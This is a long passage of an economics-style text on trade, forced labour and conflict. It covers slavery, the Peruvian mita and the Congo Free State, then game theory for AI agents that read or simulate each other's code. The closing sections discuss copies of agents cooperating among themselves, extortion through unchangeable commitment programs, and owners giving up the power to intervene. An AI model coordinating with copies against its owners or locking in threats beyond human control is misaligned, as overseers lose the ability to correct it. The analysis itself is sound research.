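A count of treaties and battles records a land sale by treaty as a peaceful exchange, even if the parties were not trading freely. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty selling the nation's remaining land in the south-east for $5 million. Most Cherokee opposed it, and in 1838 soldiers forced them to leave.

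### Trade and violence between communities

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, looked for the effects of trade in Indian towns. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had advantages in shipping across the Indian Ocean, such as contacts in Arabia, that their Hindu neighbours could not easily copy and that a mob could not seize as it could cargo. Hindus in the ports therefore had more to gain than those inland by leaving Muslim traders alone.

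Jha finds that between 1850 and 1950, towns that had been medieval ports were about a fifth as prone to Hindu–Muslim riots as comparable towns, although their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995, they were about half as prone. Merchants may have chosen towns that were already peaceful, so Jha also used the location of natural harbours, which does not depend on residents' tolerance, to predict where medieval trade would develop. But a harbour may also have affected a town in other ways, such as by attracting a different mix of migrants.

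Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade some two centuries before the period of the first comparison, so gains from that trade could no longer have been restraining anybody. Jha attributes the lasting difference to local institutions and organisations that had grown up to support exchange between the two communities. If he is right, trade can create habits of cooperation that outlast the original incentive, just as players in a game with several equilibria may stay in the one they first reached.

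An experiment can rule out reverse causation. Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly chose some of about 1,300 Israelis to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth up to roughly $100. They encouraged the recipients to trade for up to seven weeks, but sent no political messages. Recipients were roughly five percentage points more likely than the others to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the peace process.

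The stake was too small to give anyone a serious financial reason to change their vote. Jha and Shayo report that trading made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions for peace. The experiment therefore shows that owning assets can change how people see their interests. It measured votes and opinions on one side of a conflict, and we do not know whether a five-point shift would change what a government does.

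### Trade and war between states

Countries that trade a lot with each other tend to have fewer military disputes, as John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in a series of studies from the 1990s. But firms also avoid trading with countries they expect their own country to fight. Suppose 100 pairs of friendly countries each have a 1 per cent chance of a dispute in a year, and 100 hostile pairs each have a 5 per cent chance. If 80 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile ones trade heavily, the pairs that trade heavily will have disputes at a rate of 1.8 per cent and the others at 4.2 per cent, even if trade has no effect on peace.

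Researchers disagree about whether trade reduces conflict once they account for conflict's effect on trade. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004), in *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, estimated both effects at once and found that conflict reduces trade, but not that trade reduces conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that the pacifying effect reappears once the analysis properly accounts for countries' size and distance from each other. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, had found that closely linked countries were more likely to have disputes between 1870 and 1938. The sign of the estimated effect depends on such choices, so these studies don't justify a confident prediction in either direction.

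Some of the disagreement may arise because different kinds of trade have different effects. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. A country with many other partners loses less by fighting any one of them, so trade does not necessarily protect a country from a neighbour that can buy the same goods elsewhere.

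The usual counterexample to the claim that trade discourages war is 1914, when Britain and Germany fought although each was among the other's most important trading partners. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, argue that the war began between Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which depended on each other much less. The more closely linked powers of western Europe had settled their own earlier crises, and alliances drew them into this one. If they are right, the war is little evidence either way about whether trade restrains the countries that conduct it, but it does show that trade between countries may not keep them out of wars that start elsewhere.

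Trade may also have discouraged war without being enough to prevent it. In the earlier example of a state whose chance of winning a war would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 within a year, war was worth 6 to it and waiting at most 3.7. If each side would also lose trade worth L by fighting, war is worth only 6 − L to the declining state. Its rival, which also fears losing the trade, can credibly offer better terms next year, so waiting is worth up to 3.7 + 0.9L. Peace becomes possible once L reaches about 1.2, or 12 per cent of the value of everything in dispute. Many of Germany's leaders in 1914 believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and Germany's trade with Russia would have had to be worth a great deal to outweigh that fear.

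## Historical cases of conquest and forced labour

Someone strong enough to rob a neighbour can often do better by making him work. He then has to keep the victim alive and able to work, so being useful may save the victim's life without freeing him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, write that for most of history the bulk of labour transactions depended on the threat of force.

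### When coercion pays

A landowner who cares only about income compares the profit from a free worker with the profit from a forced one. His profit is the worker's output minus wages if the worker is free, or minus subsistence and the cost of guarding if the worker is forced. Suppose a free worker produces 100 a year and earns 70, because another farm would pay him that. The same worker under guard produces 80 and needs 30 to live on.

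| | Output | Wage or subsistence | Guarding | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free worker** | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| **Forced worker, costly guarding** | 80 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| **Forced worker, cheap guarding** | 80 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The owner hires the worker if guarding costs 25 and coerces him if it costs 10. In the second case, the owner gains 10 more than he would from hiring, and the worker loses 40. The other 30 is wasted, because the worker produces 20 less and guarding uses up 10. An owner with an empathy weight of 1/4 or more would not coerce the worker, because he would count the worker's loss as at least 10 of his own.

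Both men would prefer a deal in which the worker went free and paid the owner 45 a year out of the 100 he produced. But there is a commitment problem, because a freed worker could leave for the job that pays 70, so the owner cannot count on the payments. Some slaves in Spanish America bought their freedom in instalments, but they had to pay the full price before they were freed.

Slave owners seldom pay for all the guarding. When a government returns runaways and sends militias against revolts, other taxpayers bear part of the cost, much as they did for settlers on the American frontier. A new law can therefore make slavery profitable even if nothing on the farm changes.

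### Scarce workers

A higher free wage makes coercion more attractive if guarding costs stay the same. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) builds a theory on this idea. Where good land is free, nobody will work for a landlord for less than he could earn on his own farm, so the landlord has nothing left after paying wages. He can live off other people's work only if the government stops them from leaving. Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three.

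His main case is Russia. From the late fifteenth century, the Moscow state fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them land. The land was worth little without peasants to work it, and after 1552 the conquest of the Volga gave peasants somewhere better to go. The peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In nineteenth-century Russian novels, a landowner's standing still depends on how many "souls" he owns and seldom on how much land he has.

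On this theory, workers risk being coerced when their labour is valuable. Domar expects coercion to end once population growth has driven free wages down to subsistence, so workers become free only if they stay poor. If the wage in the example fell from 70 to 35, the owner would keep 65 from a free worker's output, more than from a forced worker's.

The Black Death is the main counter-example to Domar's hypothesis that scarce labour encourages serfdom. From 1347 it killed a third or more of western Europe's people and made labour scarce, yet serfdom there kept declining. Domar admits that his hypothesis is of little use here. He suggests that English landowners could not agree, because those who had lost the most peasants welcomed other lords' runaways. Russia's magnates likewise favoured free movement, since they could outbid smaller landowners for peasants. Landlords who want to coerce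 their workers therefore face a cooperation problem among themselves, which a government may solve.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the difference between east and west with a model in which scarcity has two opposite effects. An employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning any means of hurting a worker who refuses his terms. He then offers pay for success and punishment for failure. A worker who refuses gets what he could earn elsewhere, less the harm from the guns, so each extra unit of threatened harm lets the employer cut the reward for success by one unit. He saves that unit only when the work succeeds, so threats save him the most when workers work hard and succeed often. Getting that much effort from a worker with good alternatives costs more, so his employer settles for less effort and buys fewer guns.

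Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also improves their alternatives, which discourages it. Coercion increases when the gap between the value of a worker's output and what he could earn elsewhere grows, and declines when it shrinks. If a peasant's crop is worth 10 before the plague and he could get 4 in a town, the gap is 6. If the crop then rises to 12 and the town's offer to 8, the gap shrinks to 4 and coercion declines. If the crop instead rises to 13 and the town's offer only to 5, the gap grows to 8 and coercion increases. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the first case resembles western Europe. Eastern Europe, by contrast, had fewer and weaker towns, and the west was buying its grain.

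They offer this as a plausible reading of the history but do not test it. Klein and Ogilvie tested it in *Was Domar Right?*, using records of 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. More land per worker was associated with more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Bohemian lords already had the legal power to coerce, so the study is evidence of how they used that power, but not of how lords elsewhere acquired it.

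A worker's ability to leave partly substitutes for the ability to retaliate, because he can withdraw his labour instead of hurting his employer.

### Atlantic slavery

Between 1501 and 1866, slave ships took about 12.5 million Africans on board, and about 10.7 million survived to reach the Americas, according to the SlaveVoyages database. European traders bought most of them from African rulers and merchants, who were usually strong enough to stop the Europeans from taking captives by force. The buyers and sellers were both armed and met the conditions for peaceful exchange quite well, but their trade ruined the lives of the captives, who had no say in it.

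Domar finds that the American South fits his theory with "embarrassing simplicity", since it had vast empty land that could grow valuable crops if there were workers to farm it. He is puzzled that the North, which also had free land, used few slaves. Free land may give landowners a reason to coerce workers, but on its own it can just as well lead to family farms.

An owner's interest in keeping slaves alive depended on the price of replacing them. Suppose a slave brings in 10 a year indefinitely if the owner treats him tolerably, or 20 a year for three years if the owner works him to death. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 100 and the second about 54. But if the owner can buy a replacement every three years for less than about 37, working one person after another to death is worth more than treating one tolerably.

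The population figures fit this reasoning. Ships landed about 2.3 million Africans in the British Caribbean, where fewer than 700,000 enslaved people were alive at emancipation in 1834. They landed under 400,000 in mainland North America, where nearly 4 million people were enslaved by 1860. Sugar work and tropical disease explain part of the contrast, and the North American population was already growing before Congress banned imports from 1808. After the ban, though, American owners could acquire more enslaved people only through births or by buying from each other, which gave them equally good reasons to want enslaved children to survive and to keep them enslaved.

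Economists once debated whether slavery in the American South was dying out on its own. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated in 1958 that buying slaves paid about as well as other investments, and Domar agrees with them. He adds that an ordinary return does not mean slavery was barely profitable. If a slave brings in 40 a year above the cost of keeping him and the going return is 10 per cent, buyers will bid his price up to about 400. The latest buyer then earns only 10 per cent and may complain that slaves are expensive. The gain has gone to whoever owned the slave before the price rose.

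In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that southern slave farms produced about 35 per cent more than northern family farms from the same amounts of land, labour and capital. They attributed this to the gang system, in which teams worked in step under a driver, and thought that rewards motivated slaves more than the whip did.

Critics disputed both parts of Fogel and Engerman's argument. Gavin Wright argued that the figures came from 1860, when the cotton harvest was exceptional and demand was high, so they partly measured the value of cotton rather than the efficiency of slavery. Fogel and Engerman had also calculated from a Louisiana planter's diary that he whipped each worker an average of 0.7 times a year. Herbert Gutman noted that, according to the same entries, the planter whipped somebody every four or five days. Because the other workers could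 see or hear of each whipping, the low average is a poor measure of how much they feared the whip.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that slaves may have produced a great deal but reject the idea that this made slavery efficient. In their model, coercion always raises effort and always takes more welfare from the worker than it gives the employer. A coerced worker can be fairly well paid and still be worse off than a free one. The more a worker can produce for his employer, the more coercion the employer uses, so a slave has reason to hide his skills and to learn whatever would help him escape.

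Events after emancipation support this view. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that the hours of work supplied per head by rural black southerners fell by 28 to 37 per cent, as women and children in particular spent less time in the fields. Gang labour largely disappeared. If freed people would not do such work at any wage planters would pay, voluntary exchange could not have given planters what slavery gave them. Force lowered output in the earlier example, but it may have raised output on cotton and sugar plantations, which would have made coercion profitable even with expensive guards.

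Slaves retaliated by running away, breaking tools and sometimes revolting, but patrols and militias kept owners' losses bearable. Some people felt concern for the slaves, but planters seldom freed them, even after generations of living beside them. Racial doctrine classed slaves as outsiders, for whom people feel less empathy.

### The mita in Peru

Spain's silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, first ran on free labour. Epidemics then killed much of the population and drove up wages. In 1573 the colonial government introduced the mita, a draft that required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to Potosí or to the mercury mines at Huancavelica. It lasted until 1812. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) puts the quota at 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica.

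The Spanish limited the draft partly because they needed the people. Earlier mining ventures had wiped out much of the Caribbean's native population, and officials did not want to repeat this. They also had to pay for enforcement and for journeys of up to 1,000 kilometres each way, so they did not draft workers from more distant districts. The Spanish set these limits in their own interest, and the workers had no say in them.

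Dell estimated the mita's lasting effects by comparing places close to each other on either side of the drafted area's boundary. Poor districts may already have been poor before the Spanish came, so she used a stretch of the boundary where altitude, language and the taxes of 1572 were similar on both sides. Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 per cent lower on the mita side, and stunted growth among schoolchildren was about 6 percentage points more common. The consumption estimate stays much the same when she controls for location in different ways, but with the most flexible method it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

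Melissa Dell suggests that the state kept large estates out of the area subject to mita forced labour because they would have competed for its workers. Elsewhere, landowners with secure titles lobbied for roads, which still help small farmers reach markets. If so, peasants outside the mita area gained because powerful landowners, as well as the state, had an interest in their labour, even though those landowners were hardly benevolent.

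Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history?*, dispute the long-run result. They traced 500 indigenous settlements and found that forced labour did grave harm, but that its effects had almost disappeared before colonial rule ended. They found no significant later differences in literacy, access to land, roads or light at night. In *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), they explain that Dell assigned whole colonial provinces to the mita, whereas their records show that drafted and exempt communities were intermixed. If they are right, her boundary puts many places on the wrong side. Their data cover all of Peru and several kinds of forced labour, so their work and Dell's do not measure quite the same thing.

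Everyone in this dispute agrees that the mita did harm at the time. Carpio and Guerrero, in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, counted surnames on Peru's 2011 electoral roll. Families received surnames at mass baptisms after the conquest, and a surname disappears from an area when all the men who carry it die or leave. Mita districts have about 37 per cent fewer surnames than neighbouring districts.

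Many of those men had left. The draft applied only to natives of a place, so a man could escape it by moving to another community. Some communities paid silver instead of sending men, and others reported unusually high numbers of baby girls, which suggests they were hiding boys from the draft. The people of Jauja refused to go. New Spanish settlers who had no drafted workers offered wages to attract labour. Abad and Maurer conclude that the mita had practically ceased to function by the time the government abolished it. Peru's villagers could not defeat Spain, but they could make the draft yield fewer and fewer men, and their alternatives improved as employers competed for them.

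### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. The price of rubber rose sharply after the invention of the pneumatic tyre, and in 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect wild rubber in large areas of the north. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies used their own militias and the colonial army to impose quotas on villages. They killed chiefs who would not enforce the quotas and replaced them with more willing men.

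Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half of the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand, and it covers the whole territory and includes deaths from disease and hunger. But deaths on anything like this scale raise the question of why the companies didn't do more to keep people alive, since they needed them to collect the rubber.

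The agents on the spot had little stake in the villagers' future. Their pay rose with the rubber they delivered, and because they did not own the villagers, they lost no resale value when one died. In the earlier example, a worker brings in 10 a year if treated tolerably, or 20 a year for three years if treated harshly. For an agent who expects to go home after two years, harsh treatment is worth 38 and tolerable treatment 19. Wild rubber was also becoming scarcer, and Lowes and Montero (2016) note in *Blood Rubber* that villagers struggled to fill their quotas as a result. Workers are safer under someone who expects to need them for a long time, though the American South shows how limited that safety is.

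Free exchange was possible in the Congo. The treaty powers had meant it to be open to traders of all nations, and parts of it were open for some years. But traders would have had to pay villagers enough to make them want to collect rubber, while the companies did not have to because they had a monopoly and soldiers.

The concessions lasted only 14 years, but Lowes and Montero find that education, health and wealth are worse inside them today than just outside. They compared places on either side of the old borders, which followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored. Village chiefs inside the former concessions are 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, and they provide fewer public services. Yet people whose families came from inside the concessions are more trusting and more willing to share. Lowes and Montero suggest that they had to rely on each other because their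 chiefs did not help them. The victims may therefore have cooperated more because of the violence, without being any better protected from it.

### The Moriori

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku had forbidden killing, and men settled quarrels by fighting with staffs until one drew blood. Everyone on the islands kept the rule, and it worked for centuries.

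In late 1835 about 900 Māori of the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes, whom wars had driven from their land, arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. The first party was weak from the voyage, and the Moriori looked after them. When the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori held a council. According to the historian Michael King, some of the younger men wanted to fight, but two elders insisted that Nunuku's law was sacred, and the council chose to keep it. The invaders then killed between 200 and 300 people and enslaved the rest. Of some 1,700 Moriori in 1835, only about 100 were alive in the early 1860s. Many had died of disease, overwork and what the survivors called despair.

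All three conditions for stable cooperation were missing when the Moriori were invaded. Any concern the invaders felt for the Moriori did not outweigh their wish for a new home. They wanted the land itself, and trade would have given them only part of it. The Moriori had also ruled out retaliation in advance, and the invaders soon knew it. A promise never to kill keeps the peace among people who have all made it but does not deter outsiders.

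We cannot be sure that fighting would have saved them. They outnumbered the invaders by nearly two to one and knew the islands, but they had no guns and no experience of war. Their best chance was probably in the first weeks, while the newcomers were sick and few. Even a losing fight might have hurt the invaders enough to win better terms, but it might equally have ended in a larger massacre.

### Revolution in Haiti

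In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was the world's largest producer of sugar and coffee. Its half a million slaves outnumbered the white population by more than ten to one. In August of that year the slaves rebelled and burned the plantations of the northern plain. France's commissioners in the colony could not defeat the rebel army and needed soldiers against Spain and Britain, so in 1793 they declared the slaves free to win their support. The government in Paris, partly out of concern for the slaves, abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794.

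Napoleon sent an expedition to retake control of Saint-Domingue in 1802. Its commander, Charles Leclerc, promised that nobody would return to slavery, and several black generals accepted his terms. Then news arrived that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. The generals could no longer believe the promise and changed sides. Yellow fever killed Leclerc and much of his army, and the colony declared independence as Haiti in 1804. Retaliation had worked, but with the help of overwhelming numbers, a war among the European powers and a disease that killed newcomers far more often than locals.

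The incentive to coerce labour outlasted French rule. Toussaint Louverture, who had led the former slaves, needed exports to pay for his army, and in 1800 he ordered them back to the plantations under military discipline, for a share of the crop. He was in much the same position as the rulers of Moscow. Later governments tried similar rules with less and less success, as people took up small plots of their own. Haiti ended up with free land and free peasants, and its large estates decayed, as Domar would predict.

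Haitians had deterred France from trying to reconquer the country, but France could still extract money by threatening to attack. In 1825 a French fleet arrived with a demand for 150 million francs, mainly to compensate the former planters, in return for recognising Haiti's independence. Haiti agreed, and France later reduced the sum to 90 million.

The Haitian Revolution frightened slaveholders elsewhere, but it persuaded few of them to free the people they enslaved. It also removed the largest sugar producer from the market, which made forced labour more profitable in Cuba. Planters there expanded to fill the gap, and most of the roughly 780,000 Africans whom slavers landed in Cuba arrived after 1790.

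### Interest, conscience and British abolition

Britain carried more slaves than any other country in the late eighteenth century. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and an act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people in the colonies, though most had to go on working for their old masters until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its normal annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing. This payment made abolition acceptable to people with the political power to obstruct it.

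In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when it stopped being profitable. By his account, the West Indian colonies declined after American independence, their sugar cost more than their rivals', and manufacturers who wanted free trade had no reason to protect the colonies. He argued that humanitarians then won because slavery's defenders had been weakened.

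Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the West Indies declined only after abolition. The islands accounted for a larger share of British trade in the years around 1807 than in the 1770s, and planters were still buying slaves, so Britain was damaging a profitable business. Drescher's figures are a serious problem for Williams's account of 1807. Williams has a better case for 1833, by which time the islands had become less important. Drescher's objection also doesn't refute Williams's argument that manufacturers had little to lose, because a trade can be profitable to the country while most voters get nothing from it.

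Suppression of the slave trade is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because a country acting only from interest would not keep paying heavily for it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that Britain lost about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and about 5,000 lives, in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Their total includes lost trade and more expensive sugar as well as naval patrols, so it depends on guesses about what would have happened without the campaign. Britain did have a selfish reason to stop foreign planters from buying slaves once its own planters could not, but it is hard to see how that benefit could have made up for these losses.

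Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to the abolitionists' religious beliefs and political leverage, not to general benevolence. Many abolitionists were religious Dissenters and Evangelicals who regarded slavery as a national sin and wanted to cleanse their own society of it. They also held the balance between the parties at times when governments needed their votes. Without that leverage, their convictions might have achieved little.

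The slaves added to the pressure for abolition. Up to 60,000 joined a rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831. They killed 14 white people, and the authorities killed several hundred slaves in return. The rising gave Parliament reason to expect that slavery would be expensive to defend, and the reprisals outraged voters in Britain. Both retaliation and concern for the slaves therefore contributed to the act of 1833, and nobody can separate their effects cleanly.

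Concern for the workers influenced British voters more than it had influenced planters, perhaps because each voter had to give up less. In the example at the start, an owner had to give up 10 to spare the worker a loss of 40, which takes an empathy weight of 1/4. A taxpayer who has to give up only 2 for the same result needs a weight of 1/20. Experiments on punishment give little reason to expect bystanders to make sacrifices for a weaker party, but here millions made small ones.

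They also needed a state that could make others comply. The navy freed about 150,000 captives, but slavers still shipped about 3 million people across the Atlantic after 1807. Many were taken to Brazil, which had promised by treaty to end the trade but had not done so. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban that year, and within a few years its slave trade had almost ended.

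## Theory: what changes when the players are programs

The farmers each live one life, keep their thoughts private and have preferences that nobody else chose. But people can copy, read, edit, pause or delete a program, and its preferences come from whoever trained it. These differences affect retaliation, empathy and trade, though not always in the same direction.

### Punishing a program

Retaliation deters an agent only if it reaches that agent or something it cares about. A program that can cheat and come back under a new name is like a raider whose victims seldom notice him. If other traders recognise the program only one time in four and otherwise treat it as an honest newcomer, the δ needed for cooperation is again 0.8 instead of 0.5. Traders could require newcomers to put down a deposit of at least 2, which they would lose if they cheated, but someone would have to hold the deposits,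 and honest newcomers would have to pay them too.

Deletion also weakens retaliation. A deleted victim cannot strike back, and a paused one cannot until someone restarts it. An agent that expects its owner to replace it also has less to lose from retaliation. If the chance of replacement is 40 per cent a round, its δ is at most 0.6. But an agent trained to fill its owner's barn may care whether its successor can trade, and then it has a long horizon even if it runs for only an hour. Destroying a program is also a weak punishment if its owner can restore it from a backup.

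Copying can strengthen deterrence. If one owner runs a thousand copies of a program, a victim who catches one of them cheating learns how the others probably behave, and everyone can stop dealing with all of them. The owner gains 2 from the fraud and loses 2 per copy in every later season. If the copies have different owners, most of that loss falls on other owners, whom the cheat has no reason to care about.

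### Preferences that someone chose

Training might give agents the empathy weight of 2/3 that makes cooperation dominant in the farmers' game. But designers who care only about their own harvests face the same dilemma as the farmers, because an egoistic agent earns its designer a larger harvest whichever kind of agent it meets.

Designers could do better with agents that care only about other caring agents, if the agents could check each other's code. Reading code would also help detect agents that only pretend to care, since a designer would no longer have to judge honesty from outward signs such as blushing. But a program's owner may edit it after the inspection.

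Copies of a program don't necessarily value each other's payoffs. Two copies are rivals if their goals are to fill different owners' barns, but they face no dilemma if both have the goal of maximizing the total harvest, because each then values the other's goods as much as its own.

Editing and copying mostly make trade less attractive compared with seizure. The owner in the earlier example of forced labour lost output and had to pay for guards. An owner who can edit a program until it works willingly avoids both losses. A thief who copies a program gets its skills and no longer needs to buy its services. Trade better protects an agent that supplies something a thief cannot copy, such as fresh information. However, easy copying might reduce the incentive to coerce, because competition between copies could push the price of their work down to the cost of running them. Domar expected forced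 labour to end for a similar reason once free wages fell to subsistence.

### Programs that read each other

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program to choose for them, where each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate.

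The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs are a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Defection is still the better action against any fixed action by the other side, but a player who changes her program also changes what the other program does. The punishment comes in the same round, so cooperation doesn't depend on δ.

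Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem. Any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their actions independently are possible in some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the fallback payoff. As in repeated games, this includes very unequal outcomes. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

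The copy test is fragile because a single changed character makes it fail. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds run by AI systems. If the funds need different code because they support different causes, the programs would defect even if both managers wanted to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of programs that use this test to incompatible cliques at war.

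### Cooperating with different code

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its system of logic is sound, no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic known as Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

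Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making S true. The programs can prove this implication from the code, so Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of S. Both find it and cooperate. A real program has to stop searching at some point, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots still cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

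Another program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. This rule seems kinder than FairBot's, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that it makes mutual cooperation harder to reach. When two such programs meet, the argument from Löb's theorem proves that both defect.

It may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that runs its opponent instead of trying to prove what it will do. If both programs always ran each other, neither would ever finish, so Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result.

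Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε at 0.1. Ann's program has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs Bob's, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs Ann's again. This chain is ten levels long on average, and the chance of more than 50 levels is about half a per cent. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to Ann's original program. Bob's program cooperates for the same reason.

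An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, which is also what it would average per round against grim trigger with a δ of 0.9. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that the two cases are alike because the programs are in effect simulating a repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of δ. Since each program copies the other's last move, the condition is the same as for tit for tat. With the farmers' payoffs, 1 − ε must be at least 2/3, so ε can be at most 1/3.

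With three players, each simulation would have to run two others. At ε = 0.1 it would start 1.8 new simulations on average, and their number could grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

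Proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Designers can therefore use different methods, but they need some assurance that the code they can read is the code that will run.

### Similar agents

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing source code may be impractical. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents instead see a single number that measures how different they are. Each designer chooses a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the number is at or below it. In one example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The payoffs are the same as the farmers', except that T is 4.

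If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If Ann lowers hers to 0.9, her agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time and Bob's 90 per cent. Her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so she has no reason to lower it. If T were 5, her average payoff would rise to 3.08, so the same signal would not sustain cooperation.

Ann's choice of threshold affects the number that Bob's agent sees. A more controversial question is whether an agent should cooperate merely because a similar agent will probably make the same choice. Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard's comparison with two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. Two copies that are certain to choose alike can each expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperation, because it judges an action by the outcome an agent should expect after learning that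 it had taken that action.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Each copy should therefore defect, because its choice doesn't affect the other's and defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. Binmore objected in the 1980s that a rational player must also be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and exploit their mistakes.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that reason evidentially. Each agent assumes that if it departs from the agreed strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b. Suppose two farmers' agents are cooperating and one considers defecting slightly more often. Each extra defection gains it 2, but with probability b the other agent also defects, which loses it 3. Cooperation is stable if 3b ≥ 2, or b ≥ 2/3. This is also the threshold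 for w when the other player cooperates, and for δ under tit for tat, because in all three cases the player weighs a gain of 2 against a loss of 3 multiplied by b, w or δ.

An agent that follows causal decision theory defects even when b is 1. Kundu and colleagues doubt that they can settle which decision theory is right, and the language models they tested did not all reason the same way. But a designer who expects her agent to meet copies of itself can avoid part of the dispute. Her choice of design causes what all the copies do, so if she wants them to have a high total payoff, she should make them cooperate with each other, even according to causal decision theory. If the copies have different owners, each owner would gain by secretly editing their own copy to defect.

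### Threats and commitment races

An agent whose code nobody can change can make binding promises. The rising state in the earlier bargaining example could have used such a program to guarantee its declining rival a fixed share of the pie, which would have removed the reason for war. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe gradual disarmament, in which agents take turns giving up options and check each step before taking the next.

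But as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns, the same ability can make threats credible and so help extortionists. Suppose Ann and Bob are playing chicken, and Ann publishes an unchangeable program that always defects. Bob gets 1 by giving way and 0 by fighting, so he gives way and she gets 5. He could have prevented this by first publishing a program that cooperates only if hers does, because she would then have got 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. But once her program is fixed, his conditional program would get them both 0.

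Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other, a situation that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls a "commitment race". If each publishes a program that always defects, without first reading the other's, both get 0. An agent that hurries may also commit before it knows what the other side wants. But committing first is not always an advantage. In a three-agent example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), one agent's threat fails if another can commit first to a counter-threat, but works if the counter-threat has to come last.

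A threat is less credible if the agent's owner can still step in and cancel it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that this gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents and give up the power to intervene, which also makes a mistaken threat harder to stop.

### Choosing how agents learn

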